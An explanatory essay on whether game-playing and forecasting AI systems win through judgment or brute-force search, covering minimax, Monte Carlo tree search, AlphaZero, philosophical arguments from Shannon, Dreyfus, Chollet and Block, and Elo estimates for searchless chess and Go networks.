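# Whether AI surpasses top human experts in strategic games, markets and military simulations by judgment or by brute force

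## The question, and how game-playing programs choose a move

Since the 1990s computer programs have beaten the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and poker. For most of that time people have argued about whether the programs assess a situation better than an expert does or win by examining more possibilities than any person could. The argument took shape around a chess match in May 1997, when Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built for the purpose, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games in New York. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, attributes the machine's prowess to "brute force computing power" and gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two a second. At those rates, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes and a person could examine 360. Chess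 masters seldom look at more than about a hundred continuations before they choose a move.

Even then, Deep Blue relied on more than speed. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and wrote in Time that he had sensed a new intelligence across the table, though "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind". IBM doubled the machine's speed for the rematch, but Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* that part of the improvement came from detecting more patterns in a position and so valuing it more accurately. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, accepts the label "brute force" but adds that the team used a database of master games to tune how the machine scored positions, so one could also claim the victory for machine learning.

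In this dispute, brute force means an advantage gained by examining more possibilities, processing more material, or acting faster and more precisely. Judgment is the quality of an assessment or choice that those advantages don't explain. Writers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and Deep Blue already had some of each.

The same question now comes up about markets, forecasting and military simulations, partly because people had expected machines to win only some of these contests. Smelser (2026) writes in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* that people have long accepted that AI beats humans at number-crunching such as high-frequency trading, but considered strategic foresight a human gift. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about these other fields from success at games. In Axios' *Two new AI systems beat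 humans at complex games* (2022), Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University says games are necessary for studying how to plan against adversaries and offer lessons for business, finance and defence. He runs two companies that work on such uses. Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI objects that a board game is a "highly controlled and limited setting".

The settings differ a good deal. A chess program works under rules that never change, gets a clear result at the end of every game, and can play millions more. A trader's results mix skill with luck, so a sound decision can lose money, and the market shifts as other traders adapt. A forecaster may wait months to learn whether a prediction about a one-time event was right. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites research in which even seasoned experts often did no better than chance. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which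 players make decisions and rules or referees determine the consequences. Its feedback arrives quickly but reflects the designers' model of war, and there is usually no real war to check it against. Games are therefore where researchers can measure what each component of a program contributes.

### The game tree and minimax

A game tree maps everything that could happen from a given position. The current position is the root, each legal move or reply is a branch leading to a new position, and finished games are the tips. With *b* legal moves at each turn and a game *d* turns long, the tree holds roughly *b*^*d* sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go. The total number of sequences has 124 digits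 for chess and 360 for Go. Even one move by each side makes about 1,225 sequences in chess and 62,500 in Go. A machine with Deep Blue's speed would need about three hours to run through every chess sequence of four moves by each side.

Search means examining possible continuations, at the time of decision, before choosing. The classical rule for it, minimax, assumes that each player picks whatever is best for that player. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and the program scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. After A the replies lead to +5 and −2. After B they lead to +1 and +2. Then:

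- value of A = min(+5, −2) = −2
- value of B = min(+1, +2) = +1
- value of White's position = max(−2, +1) = +1

White plays B. Both moves average +1.5, but the average is irrelevant because Black will never allow the +5. A program that has already examined B can stop examining A once it finds the −2 reply, because A is then worth −2 at most, which is worse than B. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and classical chess programs, including Deep Blue, depend on it to skip most of the tree without losing accuracy.

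### Evaluation

None of the games in the example was over, so the four scores had to be estimates of how good each position was, made without playing it out. Making such an estimate is called evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the strongest classical chess program of the time, evaluated positions. The program computed a number for each of many handcrafted features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, then multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish searched through the exchanges before using it.

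Search and evaluation can partly stand in for each other. A program that searches to the end of the game needs no evaluation, and one with a perfect evaluation needs to look only one move ahead. Real programs fall between these extremes, and raw speed is a poor guide to how far ahead they look. Plaat notes that Deep Fritz, which played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, ran on an ordinary processor at 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. It still looked an average of 17 to 18 half-moves (moves by one side) ahead in the middle game, because it was more selective about which lines to extend.

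Human experts sometimes assess positions far beyond the depth that a program can search. Plaat describes a 1990 checkers game in which the champion Marion Tinsley played the program Chinook. When Chinook made its tenth move, Tinsley immediately said that it would regret the move. Chinook resigned at move 36, when its search found the loss. Its programmer, Jonathan Schaeffer, concluded that Tinsley had seen the win 64 moves ahead. It is unclear from the story whether Tinsley had calculated that far or had recognised the kind of position.

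Go programs that used the same method as chess programs stayed at amateur level for years. Stones do not move once placed, and their influence can last to the end of the game, further ahead than any search can reach. Nobody found a quick handcrafted formula for estimating who controls what territory.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first escape, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search, which gives up on trying every move. It grows the tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising so far. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) sets out the four steps, which the program repeats for as long as its budget allows:

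1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down through the part of the tree it has already built, to a place that deserves more effort.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position there.
3. **Simulation.** It estimates the value of the new position, in the original method by playing fast, more or less random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.
4. **Backpropagation.** It carries the result back up the path and updates the running average and the visit count of every move on it.

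The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. AlphaGo picked the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the move's average result so far and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is a prior estimate of how likely the move is to be good, and *N* is the number of times the search has visited it.

With a constant of proportionality of 1, move X, which has *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.6 and nine visits, scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. Move Y, which has *Q* = 0.45, *P* = 0.3 and one visit, scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the program tries Y next. If that visit returns only 0.15, Y's average falls to 0.30 and its bonus to 0.10, for a total of 0.40, and the next simulation goes to X. Over thousands of simulations, visits accumulate on the better move, and AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

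### Policy networks, value networks and self-play

Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger, but they still could not match professionals. AlphaGo closed the gap by improving the two estimates the search relies on. Both came from neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters tuned by training on examples.

A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time; the best earlier result was 44%. The policy network supplies the *P* in the formula above, which narrows the tree. A value network takes a position and outputs the expected result, which shortens the tree because the program doesn't have to play the game out. A single output of AlphaGo's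 value network came close to the accuracy of playing the position out many times with a strong policy network, using a fifteen-thousandth of the computation. The match version averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast play-out. Later programs mostly dropped the play-outs, so *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, calls the third step "evaluation".

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Its developers thought this was "perhaps closer to how humans play".

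The training data for the value network came from self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The idea is older than AlphaGo. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon started from random play in the early 1990s, and its network reached the level of an intermediate human player on nothing but its own games (world class came after Tesauro added a simple search). AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used self-play for everything and had no human games at all. One network output both the move probabilities **p** and the expected result *v*. The program played both sides, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search, and recorded two things: the search's final distribution of visits over moves, **π**, and the outcome *z*, which was +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

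(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term punishes wrong predictions of the result: a network that output 0.2 in a game its side went on to lose incurs (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search preferred after looking ahead. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. What began as search ends up inside the evaluation, and that complicates any attempt to credit one and not the other.

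AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, although it examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. That ratio is not a reliable measure of judgment, because it leaves out the computation used to evaluate each position and to train the network. Running a large network on one position takes several orders of magnitude more computation than applying a handcrafted formula, and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the self-play games before the match began.

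### Ratings, hidden information and language models

Comparisons of playing strength mostly use the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between two players. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.50. For a gap of 200 points the power of ten is 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. At 400 points it is 91%. The scale has no natural zero, so a rating means something only relative to the pool of players who produced it, and frequent draws, as in top-level chess, squeeze the ratings together.

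Everything so far assumes that both players see the whole board. Hidden information is any fact that affects the outcome but that one side cannot see, such as an opponent's cards. A poker player facing a large bet may be up against a strong hand or a bluff. These are different positions in the game tree, but the player cannot tell them apart and must make the same decision in both. How good that decision is depends on how often the opponent bluffs in such situations, which plain minimax over visible positions cannot represent. The video game StarCraft also hides much of the map. Both sides act at once and in real time, so speed of execution matters in a way it does not in chess, and there are an estimated 10^50 or more possible actions at any moment.

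Many of the newer systems in forecasting and wargames are language models, which are networks trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and to reason in writing. They have no built-in game tree and no separate value network. But many of them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each word or fragment of a word takes another run of the network, so a thousand-word deliberation takes at least a thousand more runs than an immediate reply. Written reasoning is therefore also computation done at decision time. The model may use some of it to work through possible continuations one by one, much as a chess program does, and some to weigh evidence about a single case.

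## What counts as judgment and what as brute force

People who put a machine's victory down to brute force and not judgment can mean four different things by judgment:

- quick choice: finding a good move or answer with little deliberation
- selectivity: doing well for the number of possibilities examined
- transfer: staying competent when the situation is unfamiliar
- choice of ends: working out what is worth wanting in the first place

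A person or a program can have one of these without the others. Quick choice and selectivity come closest to the quality that remains after setting aside quantity and speed. Both ideas come from the study of chess.

### Shannon's two types of program

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, planned a chess program while the computers that might run it were still being built. He wanted to extend computers to problems that call for "something of the nature of judgement", and he described two ways to do this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950).

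A Type A program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and picks a move by minimax. Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Even at a millionth of a second per position, looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move. The program would also stop calculating at the third move, even with a king in check.

A Type B program has two extra rules. The first is to follow a line until the position is quiet, for at least two moves and at most about ten. The second is to score each move for whether it is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks score high, and the score required rises as the program goes deeper, so it follows fewer and fewer side lines.

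Shannon thought that even Type B, the improved program, relied "too much on 'brute force' calculations". He compared it to a beginner with tremendous energy who has heard some of the principles of chess but has never played. A master remembers hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and uses a resemblance to one of them to direct the calculation. Shannon believed a program could work this way too, after a "rather formidable analysis of the game".

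According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers favoured Type B until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger. Type B programs used handwritten rules to skip moves and sometimes skipped the one that mattered, while a machine fast enough to examine every move didn't need those rules. Most programs today are closer to Type A, with some selectivity.

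### How masters see a position

Shannon based his description of how a master thinks partly on the work of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One of them looked at 16 variations and 44 positions. De Groot found that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts did, but focused on the good ones much earlier. He thought the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

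Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what players take in during their first seconds of looking at a position. Three players, from novice to master, copied a position they could see and rebuilt another from memory after seeing it for five seconds. Their glances at the board in the first task, and their long pauses in the second, marked where one remembered group of pieces ended and the next began. In recall experiments of this kind, masters could put back most of the pieces from a real game, and novices about a third. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, everyone put back about three or four. Later studies found that strong players still do slightly better with random positions, but most of their advantage comes from recognising configurations that occur in actual games. A common estimate is that a master remembers about 50,000 of these.

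*Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) describes how a familiar pattern, besides aiding memory, brings a candidate move to mind (an open file suggests moving a rook there) and helps the player evaluate the positions where a line of calculation ends. The paper uses this to explain how strong players can play very fast games, or many games at once, with little time to look ahead. Selective search still matters in slower games at a higher level.

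In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) had already drawn a bolder conclusion from players' think-aloud records. In one record, the player first notices an undefended rook and only then starts to work through moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", and he argued that zeroing in could not be rapid unconscious counting. He reasoned that if unconscious counting were quick and accurate, the player could let it run until it found the best move, and if it were inadequate, the player would gain nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version. He thought that cues from all over the board make one area look promising without the player considering each cue in turn. He also thought that digital computers could not do this, and that chess programs would therefore fail wherever counting out was infeasible.

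Dreyfus's account of chess players has lasted better than his forecast about computers. AlphaGo's policy network runs on digital hardware and picks out promising moves without counting out any lines of play. It need not work the same way as a master's noticing, but it also directs attention before the counting starts. Herbert Simon, whose claims about chess programs were one of Dreyfus's main targets, eventually supplied a plausible mechanism for zeroing in. If a master recognises thousands of patterns, an undefended rook can stand out without any unconscious counting.

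### Skill, transfer and the choice of ends

We can't tell from how quickly or selectively a player chooses how it would cope in unfamiliar situations, which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, considers the important question. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill, which is performance at a given task, from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Developers can raise a system's skill without raising its intelligence by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data.

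Chollet's extreme example of skill gained from data is a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and repeats the action recorded there. Given unlimited examples from a video game, such a table could play superbly while barely generalizing. Chollet calls this local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a known kind. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. Extreme generalization extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

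The distinction explains why a victory is evidence of general ability in a person but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. Chollet's example of a program is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

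Chollet also held that all neural networks in 2019 were local generalizers, though he allowed that later methods might do better. The distinction between skill and intelligence does not depend on that claim. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces entirely to efficiency in acquiring skills, but treats such efficiency as a sign of intelligence.

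Economists use the word judgment for something else again. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat advances in AI as improvements in prediction, and reserve "judgment" for working out what each possible outcome would be worth. Suppose a company can launch a product or stay put. Staying put is worth 4 whatever happens, and launching is worth 10 in a good market and −5 in a bad one. If *p* is the probability of a good market, launching is better when

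10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 4

which means when *p* is above 0.6. A forecast of 70% favours the launch. If the directors think harder and decide that a failure would really cost them 20, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same forecast favours staying put. A better forecaster could not have settled this for them. In the model of *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* this thinking is costly, and better prediction makes it more worthwhile as long as it is not too difficult.

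The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses a stricter standard for judgment in *Reckoning and Judgment*, describing it as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He contrasts it with reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment. A review of the book in *Philosophy Now* gives chess programs that can beat any human as an example of reckoning.

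Judgment in Smith's sense is slow and deliberate, almost the opposite of quick choice. Chess cannot test it in a grandmaster or a computer, because the rules already set the goal. Choosing goals matters in business and war, and the claim that war needs human judgment often depends on this.

### The brute-force argument

The usual argument against the machines runs like this:

1. Judgment does not work by enumerating possibilities.
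2. The machine's strength comes from enumerating possibilities.
3. So the machine has no judgment.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. At most, they show that the machine's strength comes from something other than judgment, and the machine might still have some judgment that contributes little. The conclusion would follow only if the second premise were that all of the machine's strength comes from enumerating.

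Even Deep Blue did not rely on search alone, because it had to evaluate the positions where its search stopped. Some later programs depend on search even less. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, and some networks trained on Stockfish's output play without any search.

The first premise could mean that recognising a promising position is not itself enumerating, which is plausible. It could also mean that someone who enumerates is not exercising judgment, but that does not follow. De Groot's master worked through 44 positions, and Shannon notes that a world champion can construct combinations 15 or 20 moves deep. Dreyfus himself held that chess involves both zeroing in and counting out.

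Programs have often done their enumerating beforehand, over millions of games of self-play, and a defender of the brute-force argument can point to this. It is a serious point about how the programs learned. But a master's 50,000 patterns also had to be learned, mostly through years of play and study. The remaining difference is how much experience each needed, which is Chollet's complaint about inefficient learning. It doesn't show that the program assesses a position any worse.

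### Hard cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine with no intelligence that could hold an hour's conversation. Programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belonged to the programmers. The list might need 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe, but Block's argument required the machine to be only logically possible.

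Shannon had already described the chess version, a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for each of roughly 10^43 positions. It would answer at once without examining any continuations, so it would surpass every grandmaster in speed and selectivity. Those two qualities are therefore not enough for judgment. The dictionary would play well only because it stores so many answers, which makes it brute force that someone else carried out in advance. It would cover every chess position, but a small change to the rules could make its answers worthless.

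Not everyone accepts Block's conclusion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent search from growing exponentially, which would let them disqualify the machine for its size. Block replied that this is ambiguous, because a compressed version of his machine might qualify if postponing exponential growth for as long as necessary is enough, while people might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's failing to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not to its internal processes. In practice nobody can build either table. A real program that plays well without search in positions nobody has analysed cannot be doing so by looking up the answers.

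A network trained to copy a search engine is harder to classify. It learns from positions in which the engine has searched and chosen a move, then plays without searching. One might compare it with another of Block's characters, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his intelligence. But Jones always has a grandmaster's move to copy, whereas the network has to find its own move when a position is missing from its training data. Block accepts that a machine's intelligence can be its own if its designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. The network finds such moves using stored computation (papers often call this amortized computation), which is work done in training whose results it can reuse with little further computation. The engine's searches were brute force, but the network can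 apply what it learned from them to positions the engine never searched, which is a modest kind of transfer within chess.

A grandmaster who calculates for twenty minutes before moving is choosing slowly. But at the human rate of two positions a second, the grandmaster can examine at most 2,400 positions in that time, which Deep Blue could examine in 12 millionths of a second. The grandmaster is being extremely selective, and uses recognition to pick which lines to calculate and to evaluate the positions where they end. A definition of judgment that excluded this player for calculating would exclude some of the best chess thinking.

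The last case is a program that plays quickly and examines few positions, but has trained on millions of games. In Chollet's terms, its developers obtained its skill through data. How it learned does not matter for judging whether it or the grandmaster has assessed a position better, but it does matter for judging whether the same method would work in a diplomatic crisis, because nobody can replay a crisis a million times.

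### Five tests

Researchers can apply these distinctions by changing the conditions under which a system performs or by examining how it works. Five tests are useful for assessing quick choice, selectivity and transfer, but none of them covers the choice of ends.

The most direct test is to remove the search and see how well the program still plays. In searchless play, the program chooses a move from the network's output alone, with no search or at most one look at each legal move. If it still beats strong players, the number of continuations examined cannot be the reason. Very fast games are a rough equivalent for people. The test doesn't show where the ability came from (Shannon's dictionary would pass it perfectly), and it cannot rule out that a network does something like looking ahead within its own calculations. It can also be unfair to a program such as the classical Stockfish, whose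 evaluation was designed to work with a search. A drop in strength doesn't cleanly separate the contributions of search and evaluation either, since how much a search adds depends on the evaluation that guides it.

Researchers can also equalize information, speed and precision. They might give a human forecaster and a language model the same documents, or limit how fast a program can act in a video game. Chollet wants fair tests of intelligence to exclude advantages such as fast reaction times. If the machine's lead disappears under such limits, it probably came from brute force, and if it survives, the case for judgment is stronger. But equalizing one advantage can leave a large gap in another. Equal time on the clock did not offset Deep Blue's speed, and it is hard to remove what a language model learned from its training data. Shannon also noted that machines do not make careless blunders,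 get lazy, or grow overconfident in a won position, and equal time does not offset these advantages either. Whether such steadiness counts as precision or judgment depends partly on how the terms are defined.

Inspecting the inside of a system can show whether it stores answers or computes something more general. A researcher might find a pattern of activity in a network that tracks the king's safety, then alter it and see whether the choice of move changes. If Block is right that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system uses judgment, only an inspection like this could distinguish his machine from a person. But even a successful inspection can't prove judgment, because there is no agreed account of what to look for. Block admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacked. Human thinking is even harder to inspect, because a player can report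 that a rook is undefended only after noticing it.

The best way to detect reliance on stored answers is to change the situation. Chollet's strict version uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Success on such tasks is strong evidence of transfer, but failure is harder to interpret because people fail too. Chess masters lose nearly all their advantage in recall when the pieces are placed at random. In another example, from Chollet, people are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. A fair comparison should therefore measure how far each side's performance falls and how quickly it recovers with practice.

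The remaining test separates skill from luck. Chess has no dice, so a long match shows fairly clearly who is better, but a trader can be right by accident. Someone who predicts the market's direction by tossing a coin has about a 5.5% chance of being right at least eight times out of ten. Among a hundred such people, five or six will probably do this and look talented. Researchers therefore need many independent decisions and a comparison with what chance or a simple rule would have achieved. A record that luck cannot explain may still come from better judgment, more reading or faster trades. This test has to come first in markets and forecasting, because there may be no skill for the other four to explain.

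## How strong the programs are when search is taken away

AlphaZero was far more selective than Stockfish, but it still examined 80,000 positions a second. A person would need 11 hours to examine that many at the human rate of two a second. To find out how much the network contributes, researchers have it choose moves without search.

In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, with its search removed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) quotes the ratings. The network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 was rated 3,739. That score implies a lead of about 240 points, which puts Lee near 3,500, so the network alone would be expected to score about 7% against him. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached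 about 4,500 after three days of training. The figure for the network alone may come from a version that trained for longer, so the difference is only a rough guide to what search added. Still, the network alone played at a professional level, though AlphaGo Zero needed search to be clearly better than Lee.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish's answers

Google DeepMind later tested a chess network that had never been part of a searching program. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves from about 530 million positions, and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind language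 models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, or about 30 times in a typical position. The network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bands and outputs a probability that Stockfish's estimate would fall in each one. The program averages over the bands and plays the move with the highest average. This still counts as searchless play because the program never works through the opponent's replies.

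The network can't be looking up most of its answers. In a test set of new games, 14.7% of the positions had also occurred in the training games, mostly in the opening. In a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% had, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%.

### Two ratings for one program

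In blitz games on Lichess, where each side has only a few minutes, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. If the two ratings were on one scale, a player rated 2895 would score 97% against a player rated 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. Many winning moves fell into its top band, so it sometimes wandered between winning plans and let the win slip.
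- Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to programs. In one game it took a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a pawn move on the next turn.

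If ratings in the two pools simply aren't on the same scale, the 2299 rating is little evidence of how the program compares with people. But if tactical mistakes are the main cause of the gap, people playing quickly were failing to exploit a real weakness, and the 2895 rating overstates the program's strength.

Ruoss and colleagues call a rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, who work on the same kind of network, avoid the word in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) because they think it "outruns the evidence". They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested any of these networks in classical chess, where games last for hours. Apart from blitz on Lichess, they know of only five exhibition games, against a player rated 2100. The time limit matters especially here because more time improves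 a grandmaster's play but not a searchless network's.

The rating of 2895 also calls for caution because it rests on 174 games and because the program had a little help from Stockfish. When the network gave its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish preferred. This happened only in positions that were already won, but those were the positions the network had trouble finishing. The evidence supports the claim that the network plays blitz at the level of a strong human, but not that it can beat the best human players on its own.

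### What search adds to the same network

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a 22,000-game tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They entered each program in three versions. One played the policy network's top-ranked move, one used the value network to evaluate each legal move once, and one searched with 400 simulations.

| Program | Policy network only | One look at each legal move | With search |
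|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | – | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for the position | – | – | 2935 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network. The expected score of the policy network against the full program is

1/(1 + 10^(693/400)) ≈ 0.018

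or fewer than two points from a hundred games. For Leela the gap is 566 points and the expected score about 4%. Taking the search away therefore costs both programs a great deal, even though 400 simulations is a tiny search by the standards of chess programs.

A better network can make up for much of the strength lost without search. Leela's value network, evaluating each move once, was rated 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which gives it an expected score of 43%. Comparing only these two programs could make search seem to matter little, because Leela has the better network.

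The two Stockfish entries show how much a program's strength depends on where it searches. Both used about a second and a half per position. The weaker one, which had labelled the training data, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad the move looked. The other could concentrate on the moves that seemed to matter, which made it 224 points stronger. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 78% against the weaker one.

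Searchless play was not always faster. Leela took an average of 117 milliseconds to evaluate every legal move once and 116 milliseconds to run its 400-simulation search. The searchless version took that long because the researchers had it evaluate the moves one after another. Their own largest network needed 57 milliseconds.

### Go: from weak professional to superhuman

The best estimates for Go concern KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it. They wanted to know how good their opponent was before they attacked it, and they had no official matches against people to go by, so they worked from other programs:

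1. A program called ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human, who was rated 3845, at least 90% of the time. This gave it about 4245.
2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, at 4395, and an older KataGo network was roughly its equal. Both figures are for 80,000 visits a move, where a visit is one pass of the search through a position.
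3. Cutting the older KataGo network to 1,600 visits would cost it about 834 points.
4. The newest KataGo network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the older one at 1,600 visits. That put it another 823 points down.

The result is 4395 − 834 − 823 = 2738, the level of a weak professional. The network alone would be expected to score about 0.2% against the best human.

With a small search of 8 playouts a move, KataGo's rating rose to about 3063, within the world's top 500. A playout here is one simulation of the tree search, not a game played to the end. Beyond 128 playouts a move KataGo was superhuman, and at 512 its rating reached about 4500. The best human would have an expected score of about 2% against that version.

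These numbers are rough. Each step assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, and Wang and colleagues' own attacks on KataGo undermine that assumption. When they estimated the strength of an AlphaZero copy in a similar way, their results ranged from 3174 to 3813, depending on which weaker program they started from. They also checked KataGo against results on an online Go server, where versions without search ranked alongside some of Europe's top 100 players. That agrees with the estimate, although people on the server take games less seriously than in tournaments and can look for a program's weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. An error of a few hundred points would not close the 1,100-point gap between the network without search and the best human.

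### The newest searchless networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest chess ratings without search on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used. The scale sets the DeepMind network's rating at 2299. Chessformer's network handles each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares affect one another in a given position, so that a bishop's square connects easily to a distant corner on its diagonal. It has 191 million parameters, fewer than DeepMind's network. It reached 2374 when it ran once and played its first choice, and 2466 when it evaluated each legal move once. A single run takes about 1/56 of the computation that the DeepMind network uses for a move.

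Progress since 2024 has been steady but not dramatic. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an earlier version that scored 2347 and 2385 in the same two modes. Small differences between such ratings mean little. Leela networks of an older design, looking once at each move, scored 2418 in DeepMind's tournament and 2168 in Monroe and colleagues'. The two networks may not be identical, but 250 points is a large gap for scales tied to the same program.

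These numbers also can't be compared directly with the ratings of full chess programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but those ratings come from a list that rates programs against one another. Subtracting 2466 from either therefore wouldn't measure the value of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it rates one network on one scale. The network's rating rose 1593 points, from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches a move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card.

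Part of the gap might come from how these networks learn. Chessformer trained on games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions a move, and it learned to imitate the share of that search spent on each possible move. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this prepares a network poorly for playing without search, because those shares are only an approximate guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and such a player will also reach different positions. They therefore trained Chessformer further on games against itself, with no search on either side.

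The extra training helped only slightly. The best of many versions gained 16.6 points, give or take 8.3, and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. Because it was picked from so many, luck probably accounts for some of the margin. The training lasted only 2,000 steps, and a longer run might do better. So far, there is little sign that learning to imitate a search had kept the program from playing much better without one.

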